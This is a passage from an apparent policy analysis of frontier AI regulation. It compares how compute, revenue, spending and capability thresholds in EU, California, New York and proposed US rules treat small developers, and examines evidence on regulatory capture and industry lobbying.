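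Competition between regulators could reward one that found faster or cheaper tests, which would be especially valuable to startups. A regulator might specialise in small or open-weight developers. But companies could favour the regulator that asked the least of them, and the government would have to notice this before an accident happened. That is hard with catastrophic risks, because a long period without a disaster does not prove that a regulator is strict enough.

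The frontier market may also be too small to support much competition among regulators. If a capable regulator has fixed costs of $50 million a year and eight developers need one, a single regulator could cover those costs by charging each developer $6.25 million a year. Four regulators would have to charge an average of $25 million. They could lower that figure by sharing tests and computing facilities, or by also serving the much larger number of firms that build applications. Otherwise, competition among regulators would raise the fixed cost of entering the frontier market.

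## Exemptions for small developers and where the lines are drawn

Defenders of AI rules usually answer the charge of entrenchment by saying that small developers are exempt, since audit fees and delays burden only the developers a rule covers. Amodei (2025) gave this reply in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* to critics who thought Anthropic wanted to harm startups. He wrote that California's frontier AI law exempts any company with annual revenue below $500 million and that Anthropic had proposed an early version of the exemption. The Decoder's *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says nobody in the world knows what happens next* makes a similar point about Hassabis's plan.

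Amodei added that damaging startups would make no sense because they are among Anthropic's most important customers. That reasoning applies to startups that build applications on Claude, but not to those that train competing models. An exemption has to protect startups that train competing models if it is to answer the charge of entrenchment.

### The thresholds in each text

Most of the thresholds are based on the number of arithmetic operations used in training. At $2 an hour for a chip that performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 10²⁵ operations cost about $14 million and 10²⁶ cost about $139 million.

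The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, but the Act does not exempt small firms based on revenue. CSIS notes that the EU can also designate models below this threshold as posing a systemic risk.

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier developer as one that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning. A "large" frontier developer also had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, counting its affiliates. Only large developers must publish a safety framework, and only they face the law's civil fines.

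Amodei's description of the exemption is therefore a little too broad. A company below $500 million that trains a frontier model must still publish a short report on it, report serious incidents within 15 days and respect protections for whistleblowers, who can sue.

The final text of New York's RAISE Act, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, uses the same two thresholds and exempts academic research at the state's universities. It will take effect on January 1, 2027. An earlier version covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a compute cost of over $100 million, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. That version would have covered a well-funded laboratory with no sales, but the final version imposes only the basic duties on such a laboratory.

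The Great American AI Act, a June 2026 discussion draft in Congress, had two revenue tiers. According to ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework*, frontier developers with more than $50 million in yearly revenue would have had to publish model reports and report incidents, and those above $500 million would also have had to publish a safety framework and undergo independent audits. A company below $50 million would have had none of these duties, however powerful its model. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* lists fines of up to $1 million a day.

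The draft's successor, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), adds up revenue and AI spending over 36 months. Trahan has since revised the bill, so the table below gives the July version.

| Rule or proposal | Status in December 2026 | Test for the model | Test for the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force | Over 10²⁵ operations, or designated by the Commission | None |
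| California S.B. 53 | In force | Over 10²⁶ operations | None for basic duties; over $500 million in yearly revenue for full duties |
| New York RAISE Act | Starts January 2027 | Over 10²⁶ operations | Same as California |
| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft, since replaced | Frontier model | Over $50 million in yearly revenue; over $500 million for full duties |
| FRONTIER Act, July version | Bill, since revised | Over 10²⁶ operations | "Large": over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over 36 months. "Very large": over $5 billion and at least $10 billion |
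| Anthropic's framework | Proposal | Over 10²⁵ operations | Over $500 million in yearly AI revenue, or over $1 billion in yearly AI research spending |
| Hassabis's plan | Proposal | Scores on benchmarks that a standards body chooses and updates | None |

Hassabis gives startups and universities as examples of exempt developers, but the exemption depends on the model. A startup whose model scored high enough would count as a "Frontier Lab", whether or not it published the model's weights.

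### One laboratory under every rule

Suppose a laboratory has trained a model with 3 × 10²⁵ operations. Each year it earns $200 million and spends $400 million on research. Its next model will use 2 × 10²⁶ operations, and its finances will stay the same.

| Rule or proposal | Current model (3 × 10²⁵) | Next model (2 × 10²⁶) |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Full duties for systemic risk | Full duties for systemic risk |
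| California S.B. 53 | None | Short public report and incident reports, without civil fines |
| New York RAISE Act, from 2027 | None | As in California, but incident reports within 72 hours |
| Great American AI Act | None if its threshold was 10²⁶ | Model reports and incident reports |
| FRONTIER Act, July version | None | Safety framework and yearly audit, if its finances have been at this level for three years |
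| Anthropic's framework | None | None |
| Hassabis's plan | Depends on its scores | Depends on its scores |

The laboratory is already in the EU's strictest category for general-purpose models, but Anthropic's framework would exempt it even after a much larger training run. The framework adds a financial test to the EU's compute threshold, and the laboratory's revenue and research spending are both too low to meet it.

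Whether the laboratory counts as large under the FRONTIER Act depends on its spending over three years. If it spent $400 million each year, the total would be $1.2 billion and it would count as large. If its spending grew from $100 million to $200 million and then $400 million, the total would be $700 million and it would not. Using a three-year total therefore gives a fast-growing challenger extra time before it qualifies as large. The bill also gives developers 90 days after they first qualify to publish their frameworks. S.B. 53 has no such grace period, so a frontier developer whose revenue passes $500 million in one calendar year has the full duties from the start of the next.

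In New York, a large developer must also pay a share of the enforcement office's costs. The law requires "pro rata shares" without defining them. If the office cost $12 million and six developers split it equally, a developer whose revenue had just passed $500 million would pay $2 million, the same as one with a hundred times the revenue.

### Relief for small firms and open models in the EU

The EU bases some exemptions on how a model is released as well as on compute. A developer that publishes a model's parameters, design and usage information under a free and open-source licence does not have to prepare technical documentation for regulators or information for firms that build on the model. The developer still needs a copyright policy and a summary of the training data. It loses the exemption if it charges for the model, according to guidelines the European Commission issued in 2025.

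This exemption depends on the licence, so a large technology company can use it as easily as a volunteer project can. It no longer applies once a model is classified as a systemic risk. The laboratory in the example would therefore save nothing under these rules by releasing its current model under such a licence.

Small and medium-sized providers of high-risk applications can use simpler documentation and face lower maximum fines. The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, the 2026 amendment that postponed the high-risk rules, partly to extend such relief to "small mid-caps". These firms have fewer than 750 employees and either up to €150 million in turnover or up to €129 million in assets. The proposal did not change the 10²⁵ presumption. It was aimed mainly at application makers and offered little to a firm trying to catch up with the leading developers.

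S.B. 53 has no exemption for open models. But its requirement that large developers describe how they protect model weights covers only "unreleased" weights, so the bill does not treat publishing weights as a security failure.

### Staying just below a threshold

A firm close to a threshold has a reason to stay small. The best-known evidence comes from France, where many labour laws, including the duty to set up a works council, apply to firms with 50 or more employees. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) studied French firms from 1995 to 2007 and found an unusually large number just below 50 employees. It estimated that the laws were equivalent to a 2.3% tax on labour for the firms they covered. It put the loss to the economy, which arose partly because some productive firms stayed too small, at 3.4% of GDP, or 1.3% if wages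 could fall freely.

The same could happen at a revenue threshold. Suppose a developer would earn R without the rule, the threshold is L, its profit margin on extra revenue is m, and crossing the threshold costs F a year. It does better to stay below if:

m × (R − L) < F

If F is $5 million and m is 20%, this holds only for developers that would otherwise earn between $500 million and $525 million. A developer whose revenue doubles every year passes through that range in less than a month. Revenue thresholds are therefore unlikely to hold back many growing AI companies, unless crossing them becomes far more expensive. If F were $50 million a year, the range would extend to $750 million.

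Avoiding a compute threshold is much easier. A developer that planned to use 1.1 × 10²⁶ operations could use slightly under 10²⁶ instead. Algorithmic progress halves the compute needed for the same performance about every eight months, so about one month of progress would make up the difference. The delay would do little harm to the developer's competitiveness, and the model would avoid the safety duties.

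Developers can also exploit uncertainty about which compute counts toward a threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, ask whether the total should include compute used to generate artificial training data, repeat a failed run or test a technique that did not work. S.B. 53 counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning but does not mention artificial data, while the Commission's guidelines count it. If American states answered these questions differently, the same model could be above the threshold in one state and below it in another. Regulators might then have to audit training records to find out whom the law covers, which would add to compliance costs.

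Spending thresholds have a different weakness in that they can discourage safety work. The FRONTIER Act counts money spent on security and evaluation as AI development spending, so a developer that has spent $990 million over three years could become "large" by spending another $20 million on safety tests. Leaving safety work out of the total would remove this disincentive, though developers might then label ordinary research as safety work.

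There is no good evidence yet of AI developers staying just below a threshold. Such evidence would be hard to find, because many developers don't disclose their training compute. S.B. 53 requires California's Department of Technology to review the definitions each year and to consider whether outsiders can check who is covered.

### Duties that reach exempt firms

Customers may ask an exempt startup for the same safety frameworks and outside evaluations that large suppliers provide. If an evaluation costs $500,000 and the contract would earn $400,000 in profit before that expense, the startup loses money unless it can reuse the evaluation for other customers.

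Frazier (2026), in *How to Handle “The Adolescence of Technology” Like Adults*, reports that startups dispute the claim that revenue exemptions free them from higher compliance costs. He gives no figures and does not explain how startups incur these costs. He suggests that lawmakers should focus less on a bill's wording and more on what happens to AI companies in practice.

The complaint is partly right, because a $500 million exemption applies only to the law that contains it. A startup exempt from S.B. 53 must still publish a training-data summary under California's AB 2013. It may also have to follow state rules on hiring tools or the AI Act's basic duties for general-purpose models.

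The evidence that customers pass frontier safety duties on to exempt vendors is weaker. Websites' preference for Google after the GDPR does not show how buyers treat exempt vendors, because the GDPR covered small vendors directly. Comparing exempt AI startups' contracts before and after the New York law takes effect would be a better test.

Exempt firms could also face some duties when they get access to other companies' models. The security requirements that Anthropic wants for evaluators would also apply to any other third party that could misuse early access to a covered model. A ten-person startup that could not afford the security might have to give up early access, while a large competitor kept its own.

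### How thresholds age

A fixed compute threshold can go out of date because it covers smaller developers as chips become cheaper. If the price of compute halved, a model at the EU's threshold would cost about $7 million to train instead of $14 million. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that covering more firms would stretch a regulator with few technical experts and make it harder for other businesses to adopt AI.

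To prevent this, S.B. 1047, the California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered a model only if its training compute also cost at least $100 million. At the prices used above, such a law would stop covering a model trained with 10²⁶ operations once compute became 28% cheaper. That would spare small developers, even though the model would be as dangerous as before.

Better algorithms cause the opposite problem, because a dangerous ability may need less and less compute. If a model needs C operations today and the requirement halves every eight months, it falls below a threshold L after:

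t = 8 × log₂(C / L) months

After about 27 months, a developer could use fewer than 10²⁵ operations to match a model that now takes 10²⁶. A developer could do the same for the laboratory's 3 × 10²⁵ model after only 13 months. The EU presumption would not apply to the new model, even though it had the same abilities, but the Commission could still designate it.

A threshold based on training compute may also miss abilities that come from other methods. Ball and Ramakrishnan cite OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, which performs better when it has more time to work on an answer. They think o1-mini, a smaller version, almost certainly fell below S.B. 1047's threshold, although it beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics.

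Regularly updating the thresholds could help, but the FRONTIER Act lets the regulator only raise them. The Act directs the regulator to cover developers that pose a catastrophic risk and to consider improvements in algorithms, yet the regulator cannot lower the threshold if those improvements make dangerous models cheaper. The European Commission can raise or lower its threshold. Anthropic wants an agency to review its criteria at least once a year and accepts that a capability threshold may eventually be necessary.

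If the standards body raised the required scores on Hassabis's benchmarks as the best models improved, a model that qualified as frontier in 2026 might not qualify in 2028. A small developer could then release a model as capable as the 2026 one without having it tested. This would be good for competition, but dangerous unless the world had learned to defend itself against the model's abilities by then. The body could avoid this danger by keeping the required scores fixed for the most dangerous abilities and raising only the others.

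### Small developers and dangerous models

The California Legislature acknowledged that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose a catastrophic risk and require another law. Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis said in July 2026 that open-source models could have today's dangerous cyber abilities, and worse biological and nuclear ones, within 18 months, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026).

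The safety lost through an exemption depends partly on how many exempt developers build models as capable as those of covered developers. Suppose five large, covered developers and 20 exempt ones each release one equally capable model within a year. Each untested release has a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe, and testing halves that chance. If none of them test, the total risk is about 2.5%. If only the five covered developers test, it falls to about 2.25%, but if all 25 test, it falls to about 1.25%. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how covering only the largest developers can leave most of the risk in place.

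The rule may still be worth having if large developers are the first to build models with dangerous abilities. The government would learn of the danger from their tests and could extend the rules or strengthen defences before smaller developers caught up. Open-weight models trail closed ones by a few months, which may be enough time to fix known software flaws but is hardly enough to pass a law.

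Lawmakers can narrow the gap by giving small developers a few inexpensive duties instead of exempting them completely. California already does this by requiring every frontier developer to report serious incidents. A government agency could go further and offer a free test for the most dangerous abilities to any developer whose model comes close to having them.

### Compute, revenue, capability or the whole developer

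Each kind of threshold protects different developers and misses different risks.

| What triggers the duties | Effect on competition | Effect on safety |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Developers can predict coverage, but cheaper chips bring in smaller ones | Misses efficient models |
| Revenue | Gives the most reliable protection to challengers with few sales | Misses well-funded developers that sell little or use their models internally |
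| Capability | Spares small developers only while their models are weak | Targets the danger directly, if the tests work |
| The developer's total AI spending | Spares small developers but covers well-funded challengers | Covers a large developer's whole operation but misses cheap, dangerous models |

A revenue threshold can apply to a challenger before it is big enough to threaten the leaders. The $500 million threshold is less than 0.5% of the combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. But compliance would cost a company of that size little. The Future Society's highest estimate, €1.4 million, is about 0.3% of its revenue. The main threat to competition at this threshold would come from new requirements, such as long waits for approval.

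A capability threshold is the most direct way to decide which models a rule covers, but a developer has to test its model to find out whether the rule applies. Even developers that turn out to be exempt have to pay for that testing. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that experts disagree about which properties are dangerous and how to measure them. These properties may also emerge during training, before anyone has tested the model.

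Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead apply the rules to whole companies, selected by a measure such as yearly spending on AI research or compute. They estimate that five to ten American firms build frontier systems. US regulators already take this company-level approach in finance and insurance, where risky products change quickly. In AI, it would let a regulator examine a company's security, internal use of its models and research secrets, as well as each model it releases.

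A threshold based only on spending would close a gap in the California law. Under that law, a company with $10 billion in revenue does not have to publish a report on a new model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ operations, however capable the model is. A spending threshold would cover the company regardless of how it trained the model. The company's accounts would also show whether it was over the threshold, without an argument about which operations to count.

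But one of Ball and Ramakrishnan's arguments against compute thresholds also weakens their own proposal for a spending threshold. If new methods let developers build powerful models with much less compute, a small company may be able to build one while spending too little to reach the threshold. A spending threshold works better while frontier models are expensive than it would if startups could match them cheaply.

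How a law combines its tests can matter as much as the tests themselves. Suppose a company spends $3 billion a year on AI research, trains a model above 10²⁶ operations and sells nothing. It would avoid the full duties in California and New York, which apply only to developers that meet both a compute and a revenue threshold, and it would not count as large under the July FRONTIER Act. Anthropic's framework would cover it because spending over $1 billion is enough to qualify, even without revenue. Such a company can afford to comply, so exempting it does little for competition and leaves a potentially dangerous model without the full safety duties.

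## How leading developers influence the rules

AI developers help write the rules that cover them. Anthropic, for example, proposed an early version of the revenue exemption in California's frontier AI law. This involvement can improve the rules, because developers know things about their models that officials don't. It can also lead to regulatory capture, in which rules or regulators come to serve the regulated industry's interests rather than the public's.

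### Why an industry might want regulation

The best-known theory of regulatory capture is Stigler's, in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971). He argued that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and mainly benefits it. He reasoned that cash is the simplest benefit a government can offer an industry, but new firms would enter to claim a share of it. A limit on entry keeps the benefit for the firms already there.

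Stigler's main example was the US quota system for oil imports, which added at least $5 billion a year to the cost of petroleum products. He supposed that $2.5 billion in cash would have been worth as much to the industry, but existing refiners would have had to share the cash with every new refiner. He predicted that any industry with enough political power would try to control entry. The US aviation regulator had not allowed a single new major airline to start since 1938, which fit his prediction.

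Voters rarely stop such schemes because each of them loses so little. A loss of $5 billion spread over about 200 million Americans was $25 a person. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, applies this reasoning to AI and expects companies such as Google to shape the rules meant to restrain them. He prefers general laws against fraud and negligence. But general laws can also favour firms with large legal budgets. Ross Intelligence, for example, closed its platform because of the cost of a copyright suit.

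The aviation regulator could refuse an application, whereas most AI laws so far require developers to write documentation, run tests and disclose information. Stigler's theory is therefore most relevant to proposals to require approval for models. He also noticed that small firms have more influence over a regulated market than over an unregulated one, because politicians listen to them, and that this limits large firms' power. For example, the smallest oil refineries received import quotas equal to 11.4% of their daily input, compared with 3.8% for the largest. The revenue exemptions in AI laws likewise favor smaller firms.

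A rule can also favour large firms without being bad. The economist Sam Peltzman gives the example of US drug approval (his view is summarised in Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation*, 2022). Companies must prove that a new drug is safe and effective, which protects patients but costs more than small innovators can easily afford.

### Moral and commercial allies

As a government economist reviewing proposed regulations, Yandle expected businesses to welcome his attempts to remove costly ones, and he was puzzled that some feared he would succeed. He tried to explain their fear in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983).

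He explains it with laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists support such laws because they think drinking is wrong, and bootleggers support them because they can sell illegal alcohol while the legal sellers are shut. The Baptists give politicians a public reason to act. The two groups don't have to coordinate, and the Baptists may well be right about alcohol.

Researchers who fear an AI catastrophe can end up supporting the same rule as a company that would profit from that rule. The same person can also have both motives, since many people at the leading developers worry about catastrophe and own shares in their employer. Opponents of regulation can form a similar alliance. Some people defend open-weight models because they believe in free access to knowledge, while investors in open-weight startups stand to make money from them.

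### What counts as evidence of capture

Almost every rule benefits somebody, so these theories make it easy to see capture everywhere. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), Daniel Carpenter and David Moss set a higher standard. Applied to AI, it gives a short checklist:

- **Intent:** did the industry try to move the rule towards its own interests?
- **Influence:** did those efforts plausibly cause a significant part of the change?
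- **Result:** does the rule depart from the public interest, on an account of that interest which the accuser states openly and others can dispute?

A rule that suits an industry's interests is not enough to show that the industry influenced it, as Stigler's own study of truck weight limits in the early 1930s illustrates. Railways lost the most business to trucks on short journeys, so he expected stricter limits in states with short rail hauls. He found that the limit for a four-wheel truck was about 2,900 pounds higher for every extra 100 miles in the average rail haul, after allowing for road quality and the number of trucks on farms. This pattern suited the railways, but something else about those states might explain it.

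His evidence from Texas and Louisiana is much stronger. A truck there could carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railway station, but only 7,000 pounds if it served two or more and so competed with the trains. Protecting the roads would not require that distinction.

Carpenter and Moss's standard applies to rules that are too weak as well as rules that are too strict. They also distinguish severe capture, where the public would be better off without the rule, from milder capture, where the rule is still worth having. Entrenchment needs separate evidence, because a captured rule might benefit every AI company equally, and a rule that officials wrote honestly might still favour leading developers.

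### How AI companies reach policymakers

For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues held 17 interviews with AI policy experts in January and February 2024. The experts came from government, universities, think tanks and other non-profit organisations, mostly in the United States. None worked for a company developing general-purpose models at the time. The interviewer showed them a list of possible channels of influence and asked which mattered most in AI policy.

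| Channel | Interviews that named it, out of 17 | What it involves |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Deciding which problems get attention, for instance by warning that rules would help China win an AI race |
| Advocacy | 13 | Lobbying, private meetings and dinners |
| Academic capture | 10 | Funding university research and providing computing power |
| Information management | 9 | Withholding facts about models and training data, or publicising only favourable ones |
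| Status | 7 | Presenting company engineers as the only real experts |
| Media capture | 7 | Shaping how journalists cover AI |
| Donations and gifts | 4 | Funding candidates who oppose regulation |

The numbers show which channels experts considered important, not how far each changed policy. The list may also have prompted some of the answers. Most interviewees did not think companies had already captured US AI policy, but many were concerned about how much influence companies had.

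Only three interviews covered the use of regulation against competitors, which is Stigler's main concern. One expert said that regulatory barriers to entry don't matter "when we're talking about billion-dollar training runs". This is consistent with the earlier Cournot estimates for frontier models. Another thought that developers were not yet seeking such barriers because they had not turned their models into successful businesses. That reason no longer applies, at least to OpenAI and Anthropic.

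Companies have the best access to policymakers. Wei and colleagues cite figures showing that industry hired 85% of the lobbyists who worked on AI in Washington in 2023. That year, 77% of senior European Commission officials' registered meetings about AI were with industry. But records of meetings don't show whether officials changed anything as a result.

Public comments leave a better record. When a US agency proposes a rule or asks for information, anyone can reply, and a company could use its technical knowledge to overwhelm officials. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 2,664 comments on 40 federal AI proposals and requests, using a language model to extract the sources each comment cited.

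Businesses cited less evidence than most other groups. In comments of equal length, universities and civil society organisations cited more than twice as many sources, and universities cited about eight times as many research articles. Trade associations, which often represent the same businesses, cited about three times as many legal sources as businesses did. This suggests that firms may leave legal arguments to their associations.

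The study is good evidence against the idea that AI companies capture regulators through public comments alone. It is weaker evidence about the leading developers, because its business group includes firms of every kind. A famous company may also need fewer citations to persuade an official. Tran and colleagues could not measure whether comments changed the final rules, because many of the proposals had not led to final rules. They add that companies have other advantages in lobbying, the media and testimony to Congress.

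### What the companies asked for

The leading developers have often called for regulation in general. Their positions on particular rules give a better idea of what they want.

| Rule | Positions of leading developers | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | OpenAI argued in 2022 that general-purpose systems should not automatically count as high-risk; Google wanted open-source software left out | The Act created separate duties for general-purpose models and exempted some open-source systems |
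| California S.B. 1047 | OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it; Anthropic asked for changes, then said the benefits probably outweighed the costs; Elon Musk of xAI supported it | The governor vetoed it in September 2024 |
| California S.B. 53 | Anthropic endorsed it; OpenAI asked the state to accept compliance with EU or federal arrangements instead | The governor signed it in September 2025 |
| New York RAISE Act | OpenAI and Anthropic supported the final version but also called for a federal law | The governor signed it in December 2025 |
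| Ten-year federal ban on state AI laws | OpenAI had asked for relief from state laws; Anthropic opposed the ban | The Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1 in July 2025 |

If the leading developers had followed Stigler's theory, they would have supported the strictest bills and opposed exemptions. Most did the opposite. OpenAI's record is the most striking, because Altman asked the US Senate for a licensing agency in May 2023, and a month later Time magazine reported that his company had tried to soften the EU's draft AI Act. The two positions don't strictly conflict, since the licences would have applied only to very capable models, but US licensing was a distant prospect, while EU legislators were about to pass their law.

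Anthropic clearly influenced S.B. 1047. In July 2024 it asked the legislature to drop a planned state agency and to limit enforcement in cases where no harm had yet occurred. Legislators adopted several of the changes it wanted, which made the bill less strict. The evidence of intent and influence is strong, but people still disagree about whether the less strict bill, or the later veto, harmed the public, so it would be premature to call either one capture.

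Newcomers also lobby. Two of Wei and colleagues' interviewees mentioned Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs who became a shareholder in and adviser to Mistral, a French AI startup. He lobbied for a provision that would have exempted Mistral from the AI Act's requirements. The exemption would have lowered a barrier to entry but might have reduced safety.

Most of the political money has gone towards opposing state regulation. Leading the Future, a group of political funds that supports a single national framework, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. Meta committed tens of millions of dollars to its own political funds. On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI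 safeguards. These are early figures for the 2026 elections.

Andreessen Horowitz invests in many startups, so its opposition to costly rules is consistent with the interests of newcomers. Brockman's support is harder to explain with Stigler's theory, because OpenAI is one of the firms that a barrier to entry would protect. A single national framework could spare small firms the cost of complying with many state laws, but whether it helped them overall would depend on what it required.

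### David Sacks's charge against Anthropic

In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He blamed the company for a rush of state laws that he said were damaging startups. He was responding to an essay by Anthropic's Jack Clark on the dangers of advanced AI.

Amodei replied a week later. He pointed to California's revenue exemption and wrote that Anthropic would prefer a national standard to a collection of state laws, but had supported S.B. 53 in the absence of one.

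On this checklist, the evidence supports only part of Sacks's charge against Anthropic. The company openly supported S.B. 53, but there is no public evidence that it did so to hurt its rivals. Its endorsement probably helped the bill, though the main ideas came from a report by experts appointed by California's governor. The charge is weakest on the law's effect on competitors, because compliance should cost little even for a developer just above the revenue threshold, and smaller developers have only light duties.

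Sacks has a better case against Anthropic's 2026 framework because a long wait for an evaluator could keep a newcomer out of the market. But Congress has not adopted the framework, so there are no results to judge yet.

Accusations of capture can also serve private interests. A post on the forum LessWrong calls it *Reverse Regulatory Capture* when companies complain of capture to prevent regulation. Sacks is a technology investor and may have an interest in lighter rules, which is a reason to check his evidence but doesn't make him wrong.

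### An antitrust exemption for coordination between laboratories

In September 2026 a dispute arose over whether AI laboratories should be exempt from antitrust law so that they could coordinate. Antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to limit what they sell, so an agreement to delay new models might break it. Ball (2025) points out in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that even exchanging safety information could be risky, and suggests that a government agency or private governance body could act as an intermediary.

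Suppose two laboratories have each built a model that needs three more months of safety work. If only one waits, it loses $1 billion in sales to the other. An agreement that both will wait would prevent that loss, so it could make both more careful. But the same companies could also agree to delay a model that is already safe, because each would save money on training without worrying about falling behind. Customers would find it hard to tell the two kinds of delay apart.

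A 2015 US cybersecurity law contains a narrow antitrust exemption. It let companies share information about threats, but not fix prices, divide up customers or exchange competitive plans. A similar exemption would let AI laboratories share test results and warnings about attacks. It would probably not cover a joint slowdown, because the laboratories would have to discuss when to release their models.

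A slowdown would therefore need a wider exemption, which would be easier to abuse. The risk would be smaller if a public authority had to approve each pause and every approval had an expiry date. The authority would also need its own evidence of danger. If it relied only on the laboratories' evidence, the companies asking to stop competing would also decide when that was justified.

### Influence through technical standards

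Legislatures often leave the details of a rule to technical committees. The EU AI Act, for example, requires high-risk systems to be accurate and secure but does not explain exactly how to measure accuracy or security. Two European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, are writing those details in a joint committee called JTC 21. Once the European Commission formally accepts a standard, regulators presume that a company following it meets the matching legal requirement. A company may use a different method but has to prove that it works.

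In January 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, found that 55% of the committee's 143 members worked for companies or consultancies and 9% represented civil society. Microsoft, IBM, Google and Amazon all had employees on the committee. Some of this imbalance is unavoidable, because companies employ many of the people who know how to build and test AI systems. Companies also disagree with each other, so a business majority doesn't guarantee the result a leading developer wants.

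The cost of helping to write standards favours large firms. If an expert earns €150,000 a year and spends half their time on one standard, that work costs their employer €75,000 a year. This is 1.5% of revenue for a startup with revenue of €5 million, but less than 0.001% for a company with revenue of €10 billion. About 35 standards are planned, and the large company can afford to follow all of them, while the startup might manage one. Paying small firms and civil society groups for their time would help, as would letting them comment on drafts without joining the committee.

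A company can also shape a standard before any committee meets, by adopting a practice first. Anthropic published a safety policy in September 2023 that linked stronger precautions to more dangerous capabilities. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published similar documents, and in May 2024 sixteen companies promised governments that they would each have one. S.B. 53 then made such a framework compulsory for large developers in California. One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees had said in early 2024 that such announcements "essentially" set the agenda for regulation.

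Another interviewee suggested that large companies may have a commercial motive for wanting the law to require what they already do, because their competitors would then have to do it too. If a leading developer already spends $20 million a year on a safety programme, a law that requires the programme costs it nothing extra, while a rival without one may have to spend up to the same amount.

Regulators also have good reason to begin with existing practice, since they can see that it is feasible. The effect on rivals depends on how closely the rule copies the leader's practices. S.B. 53 lets each developer write its own framework, so a newcomer can write one that suits a smaller organisation. A detailed standard based on one company's internal procedures would give the newcomer less choice.

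### Capture towards weak rules

Most of Wei and colleagues' interviewees were more worried that companies would obtain weak rules or none. One gave the example of moving duties from the developers of general-purpose models to the firms that use them. The AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* similarly describes an aggressive campaign to portray AI regulation as needless bureaucracy.

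Yew and Judge (2025) argue in *Anti-Regulatory AI* that companies can use safety work to resist regulation. A company first presents its tests as rigorous enough to support voluntary commitments. It then says the science of testing is too young for binding rules and calls for more research. The research makes the tests look more credible, which strengthens the case for leaving them voluntary.

The evidence includes Anthropic's letter on S.B. 1047, which said the young state of the science was "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early", and Google's comments on the draft EU AI Act. Google said that prioritizing privacy-protecting technologies, as it wanted to do, would make it difficult to show compliance with the draft's dataset requirements or to give direct access to datasets.

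Yew and Judge don't claim that the safety work is ineffective, and the argument about immature tests may have been correct. McKernon and colleagues left mandatory standards out of their 2024 registry proposal for much the same reason. The argument would be more suspicious if a company kept using it as the tests improved. Anthropic has since asked for a law requiring outside evaluation, so it has at least partly dropped the argument.

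Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, searched 100 news articles for 27 ways in which companies might capture regulation and counted 249 instances. The most common justification, that regulation stifles innovation, appeared in 16 articles. The study is useful as a catalogue of tactics but, as Birhane and colleagues acknowledge, it does not measure how much capture takes place. The two people who read each article chose exactly the same tactics for only 21 of the 100 before discussing their answers. The list includes breaking existing laws and exaggerating what a product can do, neither of which would meet Carpenter and Moss's standard unless it changed a rule or its enforcement.

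Weak rules can entrench leading developers and reduce safety, especially if deployers carry most of the duties. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models a developer that builds a general-purpose system and a specialist that adapts it. A weak safety standard for the specialist alone can make the final product less safe than no standard at all. For example, the developer might do less safety work because it expects the specialist to do the rest. Suitable standards for both firms improve safety and performance in the model.

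The same division of duties could also push deployers towards large suppliers, much as websites kept using Google after the GDPR. A leading developer that lobbies for rules on uses instead of models could therefore both avoid the duties itself and win customers from smaller rivals.

The record up to 2025 supports fears of weak rules more than it supports Stigler's theory. Large developers opposed S.B. 1047 and asked for relief from state laws, and Ball thinks that technology companies have rarely lobbied for regulatory barriers against competitors. This pattern may not continue, because the leading developers now support outside examination of frontier models and are drafting standards under the White House accord, which gives them a better opportunity to shape strict rules around their own practices.

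### Why support for a rule does not reveal a motive

A company can support a rule because it believes in it, because it expects to profit from it, or for both reasons. If the company acts consistently, it supports the rule when:

v + g > c

Suppose complying with a rule would cost a company $5 million. A company that cares about safety might value the rule's public benefit at $6 million and expect no commercial gain. A cynical company might place no value on the public benefit but expect to gain $6 million from its competitors' difficulties. Both would support the rule because its value to them exceeds the cost of complying, and both could give the same speech in its favour.

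A company's opposition to a rule is just as hard to interpret, because the company may want to save money or may think the rule would do more harm than good.

The best evidence of whether a developer is sincere about safety comes from provisions where safety and profit conflict. Anthropic, for example, has suggested that an agency assign evaluators at random, which would stop a large client from choosing a lenient one. This is some evidence of sincerity, though a developer risks little by proposing a rule before a legislature takes it up. Pressing for expensive tests of small, weak models would be evidence of insincerity, since such tests would burden newcomers without making anyone much safer.

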